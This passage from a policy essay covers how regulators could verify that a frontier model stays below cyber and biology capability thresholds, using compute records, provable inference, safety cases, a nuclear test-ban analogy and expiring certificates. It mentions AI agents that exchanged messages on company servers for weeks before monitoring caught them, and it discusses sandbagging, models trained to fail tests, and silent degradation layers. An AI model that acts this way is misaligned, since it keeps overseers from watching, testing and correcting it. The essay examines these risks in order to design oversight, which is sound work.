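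Sometimes no employee knows about the work that is missing from the records. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on the company's servers weeks before its monitoring raised the alarm in July 2026. Interviews before the alarm would not have uncovered the agents' work. Dean and Larsen's log would help in such cases if it automatically recorded which agent started each job, instead of relying on staff to declare it.

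### Distributed training and cheaper hardware

Most of these methods work best when training happens in one large building. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train a large model across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small sites too. The 760 chips that could train the fictitious model in 33 days might then be split among ten buildings with 76 chips each, none of which would need an unusual power connection. The sites would still have to exchange data, which makes network evidence more valuable unless researchers find ways to train with much less communication.

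Falling prices also make a training run of any given size easier to overlook. Chip prices per FLOP fall 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the fictitious model's training would cost $1.2 million today, and the 1 percent of further training would cost about $12,000. After three years at that rate of decline, they would cost about $416,000 and $4,200. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall by about 77 percent a year.

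*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that falling costs let more people train a model of a given performance and raise the performance each of them can reach. A regulator that watches only the largest buyers will therefore miss more and more of the people who could train a model like the fictitious one. To keep covering such models, a register would have to include ever smaller clusters, which would increasingly burden people with no dangerous plans.

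### Is the certified model the one in service?

For published weights, anyone can answer this question by downloading the files and comparing their hash with the one in the certificate. If the hashes differ, the claim may still be true, because Claims A and B cover some further training. But the developer should have to document the change and show that it stays within the claim's limits.

A hosted model is harder to check because outsiders see only its replies. Evaluators who hold a certified copy can send the same prompts to both and compare the answers. The answers may differ even if the models are identical, because a rounding difference can change one token and therefore everything after it. Matching answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that the models are the same, because a model fine-tuned for network attacks might answer them almost exactly as before. The prompts should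 therefore include harmless exercises in the skill in question, and evaluators should send them from ordinary customer accounts so that the provider can't route them to a different model.

A cryptographic proof can give stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider commits to a model's weights without revealing them, and can then prove that a particular reply came from those weights.

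Proving inference takes a lot of computation, but far less than proving training. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds without an AI chip. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

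A provider could commit to all its replies as it sent them, then prove only those that an auditor later chose at random. As with replayed segments, 300 random checks would probably expose a provider that used another model for 1 percent of its replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the provider's GPU time.

FlashProve is not ready for this use. It produces proofs for replies from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary services use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A looser check would accept more of these replies but give a weaker guarantee. The formal security proofs cover a slow reference program, not the fast one meant for daily use. Anthropic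 has released the code as an unmaintained research project and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

Even a proof about the weights doesn't cover the software around them. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic disclosed in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable that a classifier would silently degrade the model's behaviour if it detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. A similar layer could make a capable model fail an evaluation, and the hash of its weights would still match the certificate. Evaluators should therefore run the certified weights themselves, without any such layer. The provider should also disclose any software in the public service that could send difficult requests to a stronger model.

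### Domestic regulators and rival states

Within one country, a regulator can use the law to make up for weak technical evidence. It can demand cloud contracts and payment records, enter data centres, question employees under oath and protect those who report violations. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first publish their compute disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. For Claims A and B, the regulator could require a senior executive to sign a statement that the developer has listed every teacher model and every run that used the certified weights. Hiding even a small run would then be a punishable offence, though the signed statement would not help detect it.

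No regulator has these powers over rival states, and a government may itself be hiding the run. Harack and colleagues therefore distinguish what a state can learn alone from what it can learn only with the other side's cooperation. Satellite images and intelligence can give a rough picture of another country's investment in chips and power, but they can't reliably show what the chips compute. With existing hardware, states can verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They can also verify agreements to share chips if the sender accepts the risk of misuse.

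Verifying compliance with rules on what data centres compute requires new equipment. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the states would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and build another data centre that both sides had inspected. Checks on secret data would run there without either side seeing the other's data. The researchers expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

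*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, aims for equipment that states could add to existing chips sooner. The equipment could in principle consist of off-the-shelf parts, and confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would make sure the devices were wired correctly, so neither country would have to trust the other's chips.

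None of this is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author says he is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the US government build a fully verifiable data centre and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute. Satellites could help confirm that a large data centre had shut down, but they could not rule out that a rival had spent a month fine-tuning the fictitious model on one server.

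## Weighing the evidence and deciding

The regulator now has a compute estimate, a data list, a description of the architecture, test results, an allowance for later gains and some assurance that the records are accurate. None of these alone settles Claim A or Claim B, so the regulator has to combine them into one argument, judge how likely that argument is to fail, and decide who should bear the remaining doubt.

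### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are meant to maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

Clymer and colleagues begin an inability argument with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. It lists ways to cause harm with the unrestricted model and designs proxy tasks to match. The developer must then show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning and will keep failing them for as long as it is in use. The argument assumes that the fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

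*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops this outline into a detailed template for cyber attacks. It breaks the main claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets. It then replaces each of these with a claim that a test can support. For example, "the model cannot help a novice find flaws in critical infrastructure" becomes "the model failed a set of flaw-finding exercises". Each step needs its own supporting claim, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the exercises resemble real conditions.

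The template also records defeaters, reasons a claim may be false despite the evidence. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Somebody may have secretly found a better way to run the model, or a state may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training material than the evaluators have. Setting the threshold conservatively low leaves some room for such hidden improvements. It does not help with two other defeaters: new kinds of attack could do harm before anyone notices them, and developers have strong incentives to keep a model on the market.

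Nobody has shown that this structure is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case without claiming that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* considers its template a good argument for models with low enough capability, but advises less confidence as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

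Developers who write safety cases look for reasons why their systems are safe, and a reviewer may not notice a danger that the document omits. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave raised this problem after investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators review both kinds. Independent experts would write the risk case, and the two sides would argue as in a trial. For Claim A, the regulator could pay a second team to look for any attack route, harness or training trick that the developer's evaluators missed.

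### The two claims as safety cases

Suppose the developer of the fictitious model has collected all the evidence and obtained the following results, which are invented.

| Part of the case | Claim A (the network attack) | Claim B (the biology questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Every assessed model trained with up to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP fails at the 20-hour attack | Not used |
| Data | The data list contains no attack exercises | The filter caught all 300 known documents, and no declared teacher model could state the listed facts |
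| Architecture | An ordinary transformer, so comparison with other transformers is fair | Not used, because the model has ample room for the facts |
| Tests | 299 failures at 2.5-hour attacks, each on a different network that an auditor drew at random | The model answers 30 percent of the closed list correctly, and the graduates answer 45 percent |
| Later gains | Evaluators fine-tuned the model with 1 percent of its original compute, and the compute limit includes a factor of 2 for better software | Evaluators spent the full $5,000 and fine-tuned the model on permitted data |
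| Records | All 400 replayed segments and all the fine-tuning match | The same, though a few documents could have escaped the replay |
| Most likely defeater | New software helps this model more than it helped the reference models | The model infers facts that it never read |

The developer can support Claim A in two ways. First, models with more effective compute fail at the attack, so this one should too. Second, 299 failures in testing indicate that the model succeeds at 2.5-hour attacks less than 1 percent of the time. If 20-hour attacks are no easier, that rate only just meets the claim at today's prices. Any further margin depends on 20-hour attacks being much harder, which is likely because they are eight times as long.

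For Claim B, the data record gives a reason to expect that the model lacks the knowledge, and the closed list is a direct test of whether it does. Evaluators can run this test because answering the questions does no harm if they keep the list and the answers secret.

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for release decisions, but they also expect safety cases to help with decisions to start or continue training. Before training, the tests row would be empty and the data row would describe only a plan. The developer could still use the comparison route for Claim A, but a regulator should treat any approval on that basis as provisional until the tests are complete.

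### Why errors do not simply multiply

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false. As a next step, they suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying it through the structure of the argument. How the probabilities combine depends on how the arguments fit together.

If a conclusion needs three steps and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 27 percent. Each further step that could be wrong raises that chance. But if the developer has three separate arguments, each enough alone and each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion loses its support only when all three fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

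Arguments about the same model are seldom independent. Let s be the chance that an assumption shared by all three is false, and q the chance that each argument fails for some reason of its own when the assumption is true. The chance that all three fail is then

s + (1 − s) × q³.

The table keeps each argument's total chance of failure at 10 percent and changes only how much of it comes from the shared assumption.

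| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that all three arguments fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a small risk shared by several arguments soon makes up most of the total risk. For Claim A, one such risk is that the declared number of training tokens is wrong. If the developer really used 30 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion, the training compute was 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same allowances as before, the regulator should have compared the model with others trained with up to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute estimate, the choice of reference models and the allowance for later gains would all be wrong. A fourth argument based on the same token count would add almost nothing, so the regulator would do better to spend its money on replaying more segments.

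The tests do not depend on the token count, but they could all be wrong for the same reason if the same team ran them with the same agent software. A second team with different software would reduce that risk. Dishonesty could make both the token count and the tests misleading, because a developer willing to hide training runs might also have trained the model to fail in test environments.

Any probabilities a regulator enters into these formulas are judgements. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because they think that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and that using a number would make the assessment look more rigorous than the evidence allows. The arithmetic is still useful for finding the assumption that most affects the result.

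### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Governments have had to certify a ceiling by indirect measurement before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither could measure the other's explosions on the spot. Each inferred the yield from the size of the seismic waves that reached distant stations, using a relation of the form

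m = a + b × log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield.

American officials put the uncertainty of this method at about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 75 to 300. The method was also miscalibrated for Soviet tests, because the United States had fitted its constants mainly to its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, transmits them better, so an explosion of the same size produced a higher magnitude there. If, in round numbers, b is 0.8 and the difference in magnitude is 0.3, the Nevada constants overstate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, and a permitted test of 100 kilotons looks like one of 240.

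In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists argued that the yield estimates were too high. More stations would not have settled the dispute, because averaging only reduces random errors and every station's estimate depended on the same constants.

The two governments agreed to calibrate their seismic estimates together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The scientists placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a yield to compare with the seismic estimate. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December.

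An upper envelope drawn from open-weight models could have the same fault as the Nevada constants when evaluators apply it to a closed developer with better methods, and testing more open models would not correct the error. As a counterpart to the joint experiment, the developer could give evaluators one or two older models with complete training records, so that they could check whether the envelope predicts the models' scores. Following the example of the 50-kiloton rule, evaluators could also ask for more intrusive evidence well before a model reaches the limit.

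The comparison fails in several ways. A model's ability differs from task to task and can rise later, unlike an explosion's yield, which is a single physical quantity fixed at the moment of detonation. A small training run also gives off no signal comparable to seismic waves, which cross borders whether or not a government cooperates. The treaty took 16 years to enter into force, by which time any model in a similar dispute would be obsolete. Experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* also point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that people can generally use and improve.

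### What better assurance gives away

On-site measurement improved the yield estimates but let foreign scientists into a nuclear test site. Daley (2026), in the national security publication War on the Rocks, argues that AI verification faces a worse version of the same tradeoff. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a compute limit. To check whether a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The monitor would also learn how fast the other state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

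Reporting only totals would not fully solve this. A rival could combine a series of totals with satellite images, power use and hiring to work out a laboratory's schedule. It could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. Daley concludes that an improvement in one part of verification can worsen another. The proposed remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected party can check exactly what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley says that whether this could work against a state is conjecture.

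Replay involves the same trade-off between assurance and secrecy, on a smaller scale. Replaying 300 segments shows the inspector only about 3 percent of the fictitious model's training data, but a search thorough enough to catch a single false segment would expose nearly all of it. A regulator can punish inspectors who leak trade secrets more easily than rival states can punish each other's inspectors.

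Someone must therefore decide how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley argues that this is a political choice. In early 1963, during negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments chose these numbers based on how much doubt they would tolerate, not on seismology. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The 10 percent limit in Claim A and the 95 percent confidence level are choices of the same kind.

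### Who bears the doubt

A regulator can treat a model as dangerous unless the developer rules the danger out. OpenAI applied this rule to itself in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development until the safeguards were in place and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

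The evidence was still "preliminary" on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker protection for more than three weeks. The precaution turned out to be right in this case, but one case does not show how often the same rule would restrict a harmless model.

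The costs of error can guide the choice of rule. Let p be the probability that a below-threshold claim is false, H the cost of clearing a dangerous model and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when

p > R / (R + H).

If clearing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the regulator should restrict whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 4.8 percent. If it does 50 times as much harm, the limit is 2 percent. Taken literally, "unless ruled out" sets the limit at zero. No evidence can bring p to zero, so the regulator would have to restrict every model.

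Wrong restrictions can greatly outnumber wrong clearances because most models are harmless. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 models. Twenty are at the threshold and succeed in 1 percent of trials, and the other 980 succeed in 0.1 percent. If the regulator clears only models that fail 299 trials in a row, it will clear about one of the 20 and wrongly hold back about 250 of the 980. More trials can reduce wrong restrictions without increasing wrong clearances. If the regulator runs 628 trials and allows up to two successes, it will still clear about one of the 20 but will hold back fewer than 30 of the 980. At $500 per trial, the extra trials would cost about $165,000 per model.

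Critics of precaution see larger drawbacks. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly strict rules may push AI development into countries with less oversight and delay useful applications. It adds that a principle based on uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to regulate. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in mid-June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June, after the company had changed its safeguards. The article argues that a permanent block on strong models is unworkable because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. It also argues that holding back several generations of models would concentrate power in the few people with access and cause a sudden shock when the models were released.

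These objections are strongest against bans. OpenAI responded to its doubt with tighter security and more testing, which are much less burdensome than a ban and can end when better evidence is available. A smaller R lowers the limit on p, so a regulator can reasonably impose such measures on weaker suspicion. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend setting lower maximum probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation authorities do. The developer should normally bear the burden of proof, because it holds the records and chooses how much to test. But the regulator should fund the opposing risk case, since the developer has no reason to pay for a good one.

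### The verdicts

Suppose the regulator gives the comparison route for Claim A a 20 percent chance of failing and the test route a 10 percent chance. Each figure includes 3 percentage points for the possibility that the developer has deceived both the inspectors and the evaluators. The chance that both routes fail is then about 4 percent. This is an upper estimate of the chance that the claim is false, since a claim can be true even if every argument for it is faulty. It is not the chance of a catastrophe, which would also require someone to use the ability.

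Suppose the regulator considers a wrong clearance of a hosted model 20 times as bad as a wrong restriction. The estimated 4 percent chance that Claim A is false is below the resulting limit of 4.8 percent, so the regulator accepts the claim. It does so for six months instead of twelve because prices could fall. If they halved, $5,000 would buy 20 attempts, and the test result alone would not support the claim. The regulator would have to refuse the claim if it thought deception had a 6 percent chance instead of 3. For published weights, nobody can withdraw the model after a mistake, so the regulator considers a wrong clearance 50 times as bad as a wrong restriction. That lowers the limit to 2 percent, and the regulator refuses the claim.

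Claim B has better support because its two lines of evidence have little in common. Suppose the data record has a 10 percent chance of misleading the regulator and the test has a 5 percent chance, with 1 percentage point of each due to a shared cause and the rest independent. The chance that both mislead the regulator is then about 1.4 percent. The regulator accepts Claim B for the full 12 months, for both hosted and published versions. It should state that the claim does not cover use by people who give the model the relevant documents.

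### What the certificate should contain

Safety cases in older industries assume that the system stays as it was when the regulator approved it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that this assumption fails for AI. A developer may change its model without notifying the companies that build on it. A certificate therefore has to state exactly what the regulator approved and what would void the approval.

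| Item | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The weights with a stated hash, on the developer's own servers, under the conditions in the claim | The weights with a stated hash, hosted or published, without tools or outside documents |
| Margin | Reference models fail up to 7.8 times the model's training compute, and the model fails at attacks an eighth as long | 15 percentage points below the graduates |
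| Assumptions | The token count is honest, the reference models are comparable, and the evaluators' software is close to the best available | The list of facts is complete, the filter's test documents were realistic, and no undeclared teacher model supplied text |
| Expiry | Six months | Twelve months |
| Events that reopen it | The model succeeds at any attack of 2.5 hours or longer; a reference model succeeds at the 20-hour attack; new public software greatly improves similar models; token prices fall by half | An auditor finds a listed fact in the retained data; a new method greatly improves the model's reasoning; someone shows that the model can state listed facts unaided |
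| Events that reopen either claim | The developer changes the weights, or an inspector finds an undeclared run or teacher model | The same |

The developer should have to report these events itself, as the EU requires when the facts behind an accepted rebuttal change. Clymer and colleagues also want independent auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds, and regulators to revoke a certificate immediately if new evidence invalidates it. An extension past the expiry date would need a fresh assessment.

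Revoking Claim A's certificate protects people only if the developer then takes the model offline. Goemans and colleagues ask for a revision protocol for updating the safety case and an emergency protocol for withdrawing the model quickly, both written in advance. Because the developer would lose money by withdrawing the model, the regulator should have the power to order a withdrawal and should rehearse one with the developer before the certificate takes effect.

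Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. If each entry also listed the reference models its certificate depends on, a regulator that learned one of them had carried out a successful attack could find every other certificate that depends on that model.
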